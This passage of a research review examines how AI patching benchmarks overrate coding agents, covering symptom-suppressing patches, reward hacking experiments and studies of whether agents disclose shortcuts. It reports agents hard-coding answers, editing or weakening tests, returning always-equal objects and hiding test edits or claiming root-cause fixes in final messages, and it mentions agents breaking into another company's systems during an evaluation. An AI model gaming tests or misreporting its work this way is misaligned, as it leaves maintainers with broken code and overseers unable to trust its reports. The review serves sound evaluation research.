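| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
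| RoboDuck | 46.5 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 45.3 |

On average, scoring by the PoC alone inflates the solve rate by a factor of 1.83. For Codex the factor is 1.64, but 39 per cent of its PoC-passing patches still fail. Scoring by the PoC also ranks agents badly. OpenHands with GPT-5 stops far more of the original crashes than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but solves slightly fewer tasks. When Shen and colleagues raised the budget from 5 to 25 dollars per task, Codex's solve rate rose only from 59.2 to 61.5 per cent. Sixty-seven tasks went unsolved by all 11 agents.

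Only some of these failures are suppressed symptoms. Shen and colleagues inspected the patches that stopped the PoC but failed later. Of the 81 such patches by Codex, 41 added a local check near the reported crash, such as a bounds check or an early return, and other inputs reached the same fault by a different path. Those 41 are about a fifth of all the Codex patches that stopped the PoC. The shares are a little higher for Claude Code (47 of 208) and for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash (39 of 166).

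Other patches stopped every crashing input but changed what the program does. In assimp, a library that imports 3D models, a loop skipped a face without advancing its counter and overflowed a buffer. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces in the result. In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, an AIxCC finalist called Buttercup deleted the whole block that extracts metadata from encrypted connections, a patch that Kali, which only deletes functionality, could have produced in 2015.

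Comparing outputs caught bad patches that the other checks missed. Without that comparison, the average solve rate would be 8.1 points higher. Shen and colleagues read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that none of them fixed the vulnerability. Even among patches that passed every check, a manual review found that about 7 per cent of those by Codex and by Atlantis left the root cause partly unfixed.

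### A compiler fault patched in the virtual machine

A vulnerability in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, shows what a guard at the crash site can leave unfixed. Shen and colleagues take the vulnerability, CVE-2022-1276, from SEC-bench. mruby compiles a program to bytecode and runs it on a virtual machine. The compiler and the virtual machine must use the same convention for passing arguments. If a call has 14 arguments or fewer, the compiler places each one in its own register. If it has 15 or more, the compiler packs them into an array and passes the array in a single register. The virtual machine uses the argument count to determine which format to read.

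Ruby treats an assignment to part of a string as a method call, with the assigned value as an argument. If the call also has a keyword argument, 13 ordinary arguments are enough to bring the total to 15. The compiler correctly sets its limit to 13, but a few lines later the condition that triggers the packing uses the fixed number 14 instead. With 13 ordinary arguments, the compiler therefore leaves everything unpacked. The virtual machine counts 15 arguments, treats the first register as holding an array, and reads an ordinary value as a pointer to one. The program then reads memory it should not touch, and the sanitizer reports a crash in the virtual machine. The compiler has already finished by then, so it does not appear on the crash stack.

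The developers corrected the condition in the compiler, while the agent added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the first argument is an array. This stops the PoC, but the compiler still produces the same malformed bytecode. Other virtual machine routines read arguments the same way without this check, so assigning to a slice of an array still causes the invalid read. If the first argument is itself an array, the new check passes, and the virtual machine unpacks that array as though it were the whole argument list. The method then runs on the wrong arguments and returns a wrong answer without any error.

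A correct compiler would never pass 15 unpacked arguments to the virtual machine, so the agent's guard only catches a condition that the fault creates. The PoC can't reveal this because it tests only one method with one kind of first argument.

### The maintainers' own tests

A fuzzer can show that a program crashes, but not what the program is meant to do. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) rely on the maintainers' judgement for that in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. They collected 112 security-relevant bugs from 84 projects in C and C++, Go and Rust. Each bug comes with a proof of concept, the project's existing regression tests and the developer's test from the commit that fixed it. They included a bug only if the maintainers' own patch passed all of these.

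The main example is `range()`, a PHP function that returns a list of values between two endpoints. PHP gives each type an internal number: 5 for a floating-point number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. The old code checked whether both endpoints were strings by adding their type numbers and comparing the sum with 12. A floating-point number and an array also add up to 12, so for the call `range(9.9, [])` the code treated both endpoints as strings and crashed when PHP tried to read 9.9 as text.

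Le and colleagues compare two repairs. The maintainers replaced the addition with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch keeps the addition and raises an error just before the unsafe read if either endpoint isn't a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. They differ on `range(9.9, '0')`, where PHP is supposed to convert the string to a number and return a numeric range. The maintainers' patch does this, but the defensive patch raises an error. The developer's test checks this call, which also appears in the title of the original PHP bug report. With the defensive patch, a user who had reported that crash would have received an error message instead of the list.

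Le and colleagues ran the same open-source agent, OpenCode, on three generations of Anthropic's models.

| Model | Stops the PoC | Passes the developer's test | Gap in points | PoC-passing patches that fail the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 33.9 | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 36.6 | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 29.5 | 32.7% |

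Between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, the pass rate rose by 12.5 points on PoCs and by 16.9 points on developer's tests, with most of the latter gain coming with Opus 4.7. These figures don't support the paper's description of the improvement on developer's tests as marginal (in the abstract) and much slower than the improvement on PoCs (in the discussion of these results). One could defend that description by counting the remaining failures. PoC failures fell by more than half, from 25 to 11, while failures on the developer's test fell by less than a third, from 63 to 44. Either way, newer models repair more bugs properly, but about a third of the strongest model's apparently successful patches still fail. The existing regression tests did little to distinguish good patches from bad ones, since at least 94 per cent of each model's patches passed them.

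Another experiment by Le and colleagues suggests that symptom suppression can arise when an agent sees the PoC its patch must stop. For the 62 Go bugs, the PoC is a short, readable program. Showing it to the agent raised the number of patches that stopped the crash from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developer's test rose only from 26 to 30. Almost every patch that passes the developer's test also stops the crash, so the number that stopped the crash but failed the test rose from about 17 to about 29. For the C and C++ bugs, where most PoCs were opaque files, showing the PoC changed neither rate.

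All these figures come from single runs, so small differences may be noise. Projects that add a test with each security fix are probably better maintained than most.

### FLAWED and its model graders

The most widely publicised figures come from *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* ("Fix-Like Artifacts ..."), a study graded by language models. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet work for 1Password, a security vendor that launched a new research team with the paper in August 2026. They chose six serious vulnerabilities that became public between March and May 2026, too recently for the models to have seen the fixes in training. The targets include the Linux kernel and Google Chrome, and each official fix changed several files, functions or code paths.

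1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on each vulnerability with nine prompts in three working modes, repeating each combination 20 times to produce 6,480 patches. It excluded 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix, and graded the remaining 6,080. Of these, 26.0 per cent fixed the vulnerability cleanly and 20.1 per cent fixed it but wrongly changed other behaviour. The remaining 53.9 per cent left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. TechRadar's *Shock horror* breaks down this last group as shares of all patches: 49.3 per cent only failed to fix the vulnerability, 2.3 per cent fixed it but added a new one, and 2.2 per cent failed to fix it and added a new one.

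1Password says more than a third of the patches that counted as fixes were fragile, because they blocked a route to the dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications in Java, user input could reach an evaluator that runs arbitrary expressions. Both models often escaped certain characters in the input, but a proper fix would replace the evaluator with a restricted one. Hoodlet told eSecurityPlanet, in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, that about 17 per cent of the clean fixes remained after fragile patches were removed. The figure makes more sense as a share of all patches, since two thirds of 26 per cent is about 17 per cent.

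Some prompts gave the model correct information about the cause, and others pointed it towards the wrong cause or the wrong fix. 1Password puts the clean-fix rate at 31 per cent with carefully vetted guidance and 15 per cent with wrong guidance. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that goes through the paper's later sections, gives 65.0 and 15.2 per cent for what looks like the same comparison. The higher figure may cover only some of the prompts or be based on a different way of counting fixes. In both accounts, the rate was lower with wrong guidance. This matters for explanations because a model that accepts a user's wrong diagnosis may well repeat it when it describes the patch.

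The grading is the weak point. Each model graded its own patches in a fresh session and also graded the other model's. Mierczuk and colleagues found that the two models differed systematically in how they graded their own work, so they averaged the two grades for each patch. Averaging can offset one model's leniency towards itself, but it can't correct an error that both models make.

Such errors seem to have been common. flyingpenguin, citing the paper, reports that the automatic grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9 per cent of the time. With the kernel vulnerability, known as Copy Fail, the graders went wrong because the official fix they were given contained an off-by-one error, which the maintainers corrected in their next commit. The models reproduced the error in 248 of the 783 patches for this vulnerability, and the graders flagged it in 24. The count of 248 comes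 from comparing the code directly with the corrected fix, so it doesn't depend on the graders. If the other 224 counted as new vulnerabilities, the overall rate of patches that introduce one would rise from 4.5 to roughly 8 per cent. For Chrome, around 40 per cent of the patches with the right general structure moved the vulnerability into a callback, and the graders marked many of these as clean fixes. The published results therefore overstate the models' performance on these two targets.

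The 26 per cent is therefore a rough figure for six difficult cases. 1Password has since acknowledged feedback that its settings, including cost limits and default tools, may have reduced the models' performance.

The paper also includes a case study of two patches from Patch the Planet, a programme in which engineers use OpenAI's models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the programme produced 64 pull requests and 51 issues across 19 projects in its first week. Mierczuk and colleagues present the two patches as an example where their tool would have helped defenders see the limits of AI-generated fixes. flyingpenguin draws a different lesson from the paper's account of freenginx, a web server. Its maintainers released their own patch instead of the one Trail of Bits had supplied, and theirs let a client crash the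 server. Each lesson rests on two cases at most, so neither generalises. But FLAWED has no human baseline, and human developers do ship bad security fixes. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) documents vulnerabilities that needed several patches, including CVE-2018-7191, where the first patch added a check on device names that introduced a new vulnerability.

### When the stricter check is wrong

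A patch can fail a stricter check and still be correct. This objection applies especially to Shen and colleagues' figures on patch location, because an edit at the crash site can be a correct repair. On SEC-bench, the developers changed a function on the crash stack in 208 of 300 cases, so it is not strange for an agent to edit there 81 per cent of the time. Even in the 92 cases where the developers made their changes elsewhere, an edit on the stack could be a valid alternative, and the security researchers who rated Kumushi's patches accepted many guards as root-cause fixes.

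The objection has much less force against PatchBench's solve rates, because PatchBench selects its tasks by location but grades patches by behaviour. A guard at the crash site counts as a solution if it stops every crashing input and leaves the program's other outputs correct. However, PatchBench deliberately excludes bugs for which the crash report leads straight to the fault, so its 45 per cent average does not estimate how often agents repair vulnerabilities in general.

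A different problem is that a developer's test can encode a design preference. Le and colleagues consider it a strength that these tests may check a project's conventions and intended design as well as the repair. But an agent can't be expected to guess an error message that the maintainers chose while writing the fix, and a patch that fails for that reason isn't suppressing a symptom. PHP's `range()` is a good example partly because the function's specification already included the disputed behaviour. Opus 4.7 produced 33 patches that stopped the PoC but failed the developer's test, and Le and colleagues don't report how many of them broke a documented rule and how many broke an unwritten one. They describe the pass rate on developers' tests as a lower bound on patch quality, which seems right.

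Overly narrow tests distort results in practice. In *cve bench*, giovannigatti found that five of the security tests in a benchmark of 20 vulnerabilities rejected valid alternative fixes. Correcting them raised each model's solve rate by 3 to 7 points, although the best model still solved only half of the tasks. Le and colleagues describe a correct repair to Fiber, a Go web framework, that one version of their software scored as a failure. The agent had added its own cases to a test file, so the developer's test could no longer be applied to it. Their main experiments avoid this by restoring such files before testing.

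The reference fix can also be wrong, as it was for Copy Fail. Shen and colleagues found a commit in the Skia graphics library that a public dataset lists as the fix for a buffer overflow. The commit deleted a macro, which changed the input format the test program reads, so the old PoC no longer triggered the crash even though the overflow was still there. A benchmark that used this commit as its standard would be comparing agents' patches with a human patch that only suppressed the symptom. Shen and colleagues therefore checked every reference patch by hand.

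These errors run in both directions, and most of the measured ones amount to a few percentage points. PatchBench and the study by Le and colleagues find gaps of 30 points or more using quite different checks. Narrow tests alone are unlikely to explain gaps that large.

### The ungraded explanation

None of these benchmarks grades what the agent says about its patch. Every agent in PatchBench is prompted to "target the underlying root cause", so it would be unsurprising for an agent to claim in its closing message that it had. Shen and colleagues run the patched program and leave the message out of the score. Le and colleagues quote two closing messages, but only as evidence that an agent had found the official fix. In one case, the agent had downloaded the fix for a Go compression library. It accurately stated in its message that its patch followed the same approach as an earlier fix, and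 cited its address. The FLAWED software checks each run's transcript for whether the model looked up the answer.

The failure rates therefore don't measure how often agents falsely claim to have fixed the root cause. Codex wrote 81 patches for PatchBench that stopped the PoC but failed the stricter checks, and nobody has counted how many of them were presented as root-cause fixes. The mruby patch would have received the same score whether the agent wrote "fixed the argument packing" or "guards the crash site; the compiler fault remains".

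## Experiments in which an agent can pass the tests without fixing the defect

PatchBench needs fuzzers and a verified reference patch to show that an accepted repair left its fault in place. Researchers can also make shortcuts easier to recognise by controlling the tests. They let the agent read and edit the tests, or add a test that contradicts the specification, and then observe how the agent gets the tests to pass. Many of the tasks are programming-contest problems rather than bug repairs, but the agent's shortcuts are like those in the token example, such as special-casing an input or weakening an assertion. Some of these experiments also record what the agent discloses afterwards.

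### Tests that invite a shortcut

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. The agent works in a folder that holds the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test inputs with their expected outputs, and a script that runs the tests, so it can look up the answers or edit the script. The researchers held back up to ten tests per problem without telling the agent, checked whether the test files had changed, and had language models read the submitted code. A person then reviewed the flagged cases.

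Nine of the problems have faulty tests. Some tests accept only one answer where the problem allows several, and others use data that break the problem's own rules. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers once, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 three times, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro never. On the nine with faulty tests, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times, and Gemini CLI twice. For at least one of the nine, the expected output is arbitrary, so an agent can hardly pass without cheating.

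Claude Code submitted what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions to about a fifth of the sound problems. A heuristic solution might compute the answer properly for small inputs and return zero for all large ones, because zero is usually right. Three of the heuristic solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made every task in *ImpossibleBench* impossible to pass honestly. They had a language model alter the tests of LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench in two ways. A "one-off" change replaces an expected value, for example requiring 3 from a function that should return 2. A "conflicting" change keeps the original assertion and adds one that contradicts it. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test that the maintainers' fix or the unpatched program could pass. They told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests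 alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

This rule is a little too strict for one of their own examples. In astropy, an astronomy library, an error message named the wrong attribute. The altered test requires the message to match both the name of the missing attribute and the name of the property that tried to read it, so a message containing both would pass. Writing such a message would depart from the request, but it is hardly comparable to deleting a security check.

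GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased inputs, returned objects that compare equal to anything, and used hidden counters to make the same call return different answers.

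On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under a looser prompt and 1 per cent under the strict one. On SWE-bench, the strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also reduced the number of ordinary tasks that agents solved. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 per cent.

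These experiments don't estimate how often a model takes shortcuts in ordinary work, because the rate can move from 92 to 1 per cent with the wording of a prompt. The settings also encourage exploitation, and most real tests don't contradict the specification. The differences between conditions are more informative than the rates.

### Refining patches against generated tests

A patch can also overfit when the researchers haven't set a trap. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied a common repair workflow on 449 tasks derived from SWE-bench. One tool writes a patch, and another writes a test from the bug report. The test should fail on the old code and pass on the patched code. If it doesn't, a language model reads the execution logs and revises the patch or the test, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then ran the benchmark's hidden tests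 on the result.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 first patches passed their generated test, but 50 of these (21.8 per cent) failed the hidden tests. Revision produced another 22 patches that passed the generated test, about two thirds of which failed the hidden tests, raising the overfitting rate to 25.5 per cent. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 33.0 to 35.9 per cent.

These 22 cases were probably harder than average, because the first attempt had not worked. Seven of the 22 passed the hidden tests, but one of those bugs already had a correct patch before revision, and revision broke two other correct patches. The net gain of four repaired bugs still did not justify about 14 new patches that looked right but were wrong. Even with the test's code hidden from the model during revision, 13 of the 18 patches it produced failed.

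In one bug, astropy handled single and double quotes inconsistently when a string was empty, and the revised patch chained three text replacements to satisfy the generated test. Other overfitting patches may have come from faithfully following a bad test, because the test generator produced a valid test for only 63 per cent of bugs. An agent that follows a bad test in this way has misdiagnosed the bug, so it has no shortcut to disclose.

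### How training could reinforce the shortcut and the report

Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning, with test results as the reward. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, describe one such procedure for a small coding agent built at Microsoft Research. The model attempts each task eight times. An attempt earns a reward R of about 1 if it passes the hidden tests and 0 if it fails. The training software converts each reward into an advantage,

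A = (R − mean reward of the eight attempts) / standard deviation of the eight rewards.

Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose that out of eight attempts, two repair the bug, one special-cases the tested input and passes, and five fail. The mean reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each failing attempt gets an advantage of about −0.77. Each passing attempt gets about 1.29, so training reinforces the special case as strongly as each repair.

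Whether this happens in practice depends on how often shortcuts pass. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviewed a Qwen model's training runs, 60.0 per cent of which passed. Runs that overfitted to visible tests made up 30 per cent of the total, and 51.6 per cent of them passed. Runs that tampered with tests were rarer, and 47.3 per cent of them passed. Only runs that looked for an existing solution elsewhere did better than average. These figures suggest that training would favour copying over special-casing. However, agents may special-case more often on hard tasks, and the advantage used in training compares attempts at the same task, so the averages can't show which behaviour training would favour.

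In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models against tests that a program could pass by interfering with the test run. Reward hacking increased in all four models. This is direct experimental support for the first step of the argument, that rewarding test results can reinforce shortcuts.

In the second step, training can reinforce a false report. In Kim and colleagues' procedure, the advantage applies to everything the model writes in an attempt, including its closing message. If the special-casing attempt ends with "fixed the root cause", that sentence also gets an advantage of 1.29, although nobody has graded it. A human or model grader who preferred confident reports to hedged ones and didn't check them against the diff would reward the false sentence directly.

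Both routes to false reports remain hypotheses. A proper test would train copies of one model with and without a reward for its reports, then compare how often each makes false claims about its patches. The nearest evidence is a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, cited by Hu and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made a model's incorrect answers more convincing without making its answers more correct. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the models' reasoning often omitted the hack or presented it as legitimate, even though the reward did not favour concealment. That finding covers the models' reasoning, not their final reports. Other researchers have found that penalising a model for disclosing a shortcut can teach it to hide shortcuts.

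Kim and colleagues also searched attempts at training tasks for confident language about the final result. They found it in 65.1 per cent of failed attempts, and the rate was 7 percentage points higher in successful ones. Because confident wording is slightly associated with reward, training on test results alone could lead a model to use it more. The difference is so small that a maintainer can learn almost nothing from a confident ending about whether the patch works.

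Developers could reward disclosure instead. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI listed difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the contributing problems and proposed rewarding agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

### What agents disclose afterwards

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave agents such an exit without retraining them. The August 2026 experiment used EvilGenie's nine faulty problems and eight models from five developers, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of five conditions, for 360 runs per condition. A run counted as reward hacking if the agent hard-coded an answer or edited a test file.

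In two conditions, the agent had an escalation channel, a tool for reporting problems with the task to a human reviewer. Two conditions included a policy document that prohibited hard-coding and test edits. The prompt-only condition added a brief instruction against reward hacking. Gomez judged solutions with separately written checkers because the original tests were faulty.

| Condition | Reward hacking | Runs with an escalation report | Correct solutions |
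|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.6% | no channel | 50.6% |
| Prompt only | 16.9% | no channel | 50.3% |
| Escalation channel | 15.0% | 16.4% | 53.6% |
| Policy | 9.7% | no channel | 53.1% |
| Policy and channel | 5.3% | 26.4% | 52.5% |

With both the policy and the channel, six of the eight models stopped hacking, and only the two Gemini models continued. The channel's own effect is harder to isolate because the prompts that introduced it also told agents that reporting a problem was always preferable to gaming the tests. The combined prompt also required them to report a conflict with the policy instead of proceeding. The baseline rate is high partly because Gomez screened 14 models and kept only those that hacked in at least 8 per cent of runs. The average across all 14 was about 15 per cent.

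Agents didn't need a special tool to disclose a problem, since they could always mention it in the submitted answer, for instance in a code comment, but they seldom did. A language model that classified the records found a concern about the tests in the reasoning or code comments of 797 of the 1,800 runs (44.3 per cent), but in the submitted answer of only 213 (11.8 per cent).

These counts concern faults in the tests, and an agent that mentions a faulty test hasn't necessarily taken a shortcut. A narrower count covers only test-file edits. Outside the prompt-only condition, the agent edited a test file in 95 runs and disclosed the edit in its submitted answer in 3 of them.

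| Outcome of the run with edited tests | Runs | Edit disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 70 | 2 |
| Incorrect solution that passed the edited tests | 10 | 0 |
| Other or undetermined | 15 | 1 |

In the 70 runs with correct solutions, the agent solved the problem but didn't mention that it had changed the tests. The ten incorrect solutions that passed are closer to symptom suppression. All ten came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of the submitted answers disclosed the edit. These are omissions, though, and the count doesn't show how many of the answers also claimed to have solved the problem.

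The setting affected disclosure as well as hacking. Without the channel, submitted answers revealed the tests' defect in a further 2.4 per cent of runs where the reasoning and comments had not, compared with a further 9.9 per cent with the channel. After an agent filed a report, the tool's automatic reply suggested submitting a partial solution with a comment explaining the issue, which probably accounts for much of the increase. Some agents may therefore have failed to disclose the defect because nobody had told them where to put the information.

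Kim and colleagues review the closing message separately from the patch. In their scheme for reviewing FrogNano's runs, an "unverified success claim" is one where the agent says in its final message that the tests pass, but the record contains no passing test run. They treat this as a problem of reporting integrity that isn't enough by itself to count a run as reward hacking. If the test output is cut off in the record, the reviewer must mark the claim as unclear.

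Another reporting problem is a new test that cannot fail. In a scikit-learn task, an agent wrote a test asserting that every threshold was at most 1 or at least 0, which is true of any number. The agent presumably meant "and". This may have been an honest mistake, but citing the test as verification would still mislead a maintainer.

Special-casing and broad exception handling have their own categories, and both count as hacking. One special-case patch switches to a different method for matrices with at least five rows, the size at which the reported failure begins. Kim and colleagues' published hacking rates range from about 1 to 3 per cent of runs, depending on which figure one uses, and none includes runs whose only fault is a false report.

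The category for unverified claims can also miss false claims about root causes. If an agent special-cases the token `t1`, runs the visible test, sees it pass, and writes "fixed the unit mismatch; all tests pass", the category doesn't apply because the run verified the claim about the tests. The root-cause claim is still false. Conversely, the category can include claims that turn out to be true.

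In a run on a Django bug, the agent's closing message was misleading in another way. The agent downloaded the maintainers' fix for the bug, submitted the same code, and finished with "Fix verified correct. Task complete." In the published excerpt of the run, the only test command fails because the test runner isn't installed. The patch does fix the bug, but the message omits the patch's source and may overstate how well the agent checked it. Kim and colleagues label this an effective hack in an appendix, although they report elsewhere that none of the final model's hacking attempts succeeded.

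### Evidence that a model registered its shortcut

Researchers can show that a false claim was an undisclosed shortcut, rather than a misdiagnosis or misdescription, only with evidence that the model had detected what its patch failed to do. They can look for this evidence in the model's recorded reasoning, its answers to later questions, and its behaviour when disclosure has little downside.

Reasoning text is most useful when the model identifies the shortcut before it writes the final message. Kim and colleagues found a small group of late failures on SWE-bench in which the agent understood the task and found the right files but submitted an incorrect patch. In almost all of these, the agent had acknowledged that the patch was incomplete, often after judging the task too hard. If such an agent claimed a full repair, its own record would contradict the claim.

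A complaint about a test is weaker evidence. Gomez found that the agent had voiced a concern about the tests in 68 of 103 runs in which it edited them and submitted a correct solution. This shows that the agent had noticed a fault in the tests, but not that it regarded its edit as improper, since correcting a wrong test is often part of a programmer's job.

The absence of an acknowledgement shows even less. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the tests' defect in 46 submitted answers, but in the reasoning and comments of only 23 runs. In at least half of those 46 runs, the model stated a diagnosis in its answer that was missing from its visible reasoning and comments. Claude Fable 5 identified the defect in only 23 submitted answers, but in the reasoning and comments of 176 runs. A ranking of models by how often their reasoning mentions a defect would partly reflect how much reasoning they leave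 in the record.

When a model is questioned afterwards, it can reread the transcript and recognise a shortcut that it had not noticed when it wrote the message. One control would be to give the same transcript to a fresh copy of the model. If the copy identifies the shortcut equally well, the original model's admission is not evidence that it knew about the shortcut when it wrote the message. A denial is also inconclusive, because a model may understand what a reward hack is but fail to recognise its own. When Hu and colleagues questioned one of their trained models, it still classified the techniques as reward hacks in general, but described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking.

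OpenAI has tried to make such admissions more reliable through training. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a dedicated reporting channel that, in Gomez's summary, requires reinforcement learning and elicits reports of misbehaviour after the fact. A maintainer could reject a patch if the confession contradicted the original report. But a confession has the same weakness as any later answer as evidence that the model knew its original report was false, and the training may have taught the model to find shortcuts it would otherwise have missed.

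Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for human intervention, which ended the run immediately. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The standard prompt had already told agents to look for faulty tests and stop if they found one, but the software kept returning failed submissions for another try until the flag gave agents a way to end the run. The fall suggests that GPT-5 could recognise many of the contradictions in tasks where it otherwise cheated, though the new instruction may also have prompted it to look harder.

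Disclosure was easier still in Gomez's experiment, because an agent could file a report and keep working. Under the combined condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro filed 24 reports and still submitted a correct solution in 10 of those runs. Across all models, 153 of the 154 reports identified the actual defect, so the agents could clearly diagnose these faults. But 152 of the reports came from runs without any hacking, so they are only indirect evidence of what a model had recognised in the runs where it cheated.

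Gomez's ten incorrect solutions that passed edited tests come closest to a documented case of knowing misstatement, because the agent changed the tests and didn't say so. But the count of voiced concerns covers only runs with correct solutions, so it doesn't show what the model had written about its edits in those ten.

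## Studies that check the explanation itself

Gomez could count how often the submitted answers mentioned an agent's edits to test files because those edits are on record. A wrong diagnosis leaves no such record, so somebody has to compare the explanation with the bug to find it.

An explanation can contain four claims that a reader can check separately: where the bug is, why it occurs, what the patch changes, and whether that change removes the cause. Suppose an agent patches the token example by catching the exception, then writes, "`check_expiry` compares milliseconds with seconds. I converted the clock to seconds, which fixes the mismatch." The agent has the location and cause right, but the diff would show that it never converted the clock, so the mismatch remains. A grader who checked only the diagnosis would mark this explanation correct.

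### Grading by hand

Yoshida, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mutation Analysis for LLM-based Repair of Quantum Programs*, had GPT-5 repair 18 buggy quantum programs and explain each repair. They used four prompts that revealed different amounts about the program's runtime behaviour. Two raters graded one explanation per program and prompt, 72 in all. They graded what each explanation said about the bug's location, its cause and the change separately, each for correctness, completeness and needless complexity. The table adds up the correctness and completeness grades over the four prompts.

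| Part of the explanation | Correct, of 72 | Complete, of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the bug | 51 | 55 |
| Cause | 51 | 64 |
| Change | 28 | 58 |

The low figure for the change may not be evidence of misdescription. The raters judged correctness against the developer's fixed code, so an accurate explanation of a different valid fix could still fail. They judged completeness against the model's patch, and 58 explanations covered every change. Neither grade measures whether the statements about the model's patch were true, and the raters did not separately grade the claim that the change removes the cause.

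Raters also find it hard to grade explanations consistently. The two agreed on 79.2 per cent of their 648 judgements, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Their kappa of 0.48 implies a chance agreement of about 60 per cent, so they achieved roughly half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

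GPT-5 did not explain causes more accurately when it patched more programs. With the plainest prompt, it produced a passing patch within five attempts for 14 of the 18 programs, and 14 of the graded explanations gave the right cause. With the most informative prompt, it produced a passing patch for 17 programs, and 12 explanations gave the right cause. A difference of two explanations could easily be noise, but these results don't suggest that a higher repair rate makes the stated cause more reliable.

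### MetaReJ

In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) graded far more explanations, 1,756 in total, and then tried to automate the grading. The explanations came from three repair systems: ThinkRepair and MORepair, which run on the small open model CodeLlama 13B, and ReInFix, an agent that runs on GPT-4o. Two annotators compared each explanation with the buggy program, the developer's fix, the model's patch and the failing tests, and a third joined them when they disagreed or were unsure. Each reading took about three minutes, for a total of 178 hours, and the annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.78.

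The annotators found 1,217 of the explanations (69.3 per cent) incorrect. This figure is weak evidence about current agents, since the underlying models are old. A maintainer would also see a different share of false explanations, because the researchers removed incomplete and duplicate responses but did not select for patches that pass the tests.

Their main example is JacksonCore-8, a bug in Jackson, a Java library for reading and writing JSON. The method `getTextBuffer` returns stored text as an array of characters. If the text is in a single segment, the method returns that segment without checking whether it is null. ReInFix identified the missing null check and added it, which is the correct repair. ThinkRepair attributed the bug to returning the segment, which is the correct behavior when the segment exists. Its patch passed every available test but was wrong.

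The researchers' detector, MetaReJ, has to tell these two explanations apart without being given the right answer. It uses metamorphic testing, which checks a system's answers to related inputs for contradictions. If a model diagnoses a bug correctly, its explanation of the same bug in a rewritten program should also apply to the original program, but its explanation of a different bug should not.

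MetaReJ first rewrites the buggy program, using 40 kinds of rewrite that preserve the program's behaviour, including the bug, and 20 that alter it. For `getTextBuffer`, one variant nests the same checks as `if`–`else` blocks, and another changes `_inputStart >= 0` to `_inputStart > 0`. MetaReJ then runs the tests and keeps a behaviour-preserving variant only if it fails the same tests as the original, and a behaviour-altering variant only if it fails different ones. To avoid near-duplicates, it sorts each of these two groups into five clusters and picks one variant from each cluster.

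The model then sees each variant, together with its own original patch, and has to explain how to fix the variant. In a separate prompt, it sees the original program with one of these new explanations and has to say whether the explanation applies. The answer should be "yes" for the five preserved variants and "no" for the five altered ones. MetaReJ computes a violation score,

V = (contradictory answers + ½ × "not sure" answers) / 10,

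and flags the original explanation as incorrect if V is above 0.5. For example, four contradictory answers and three of "not sure" give 0.55, which is just enough.

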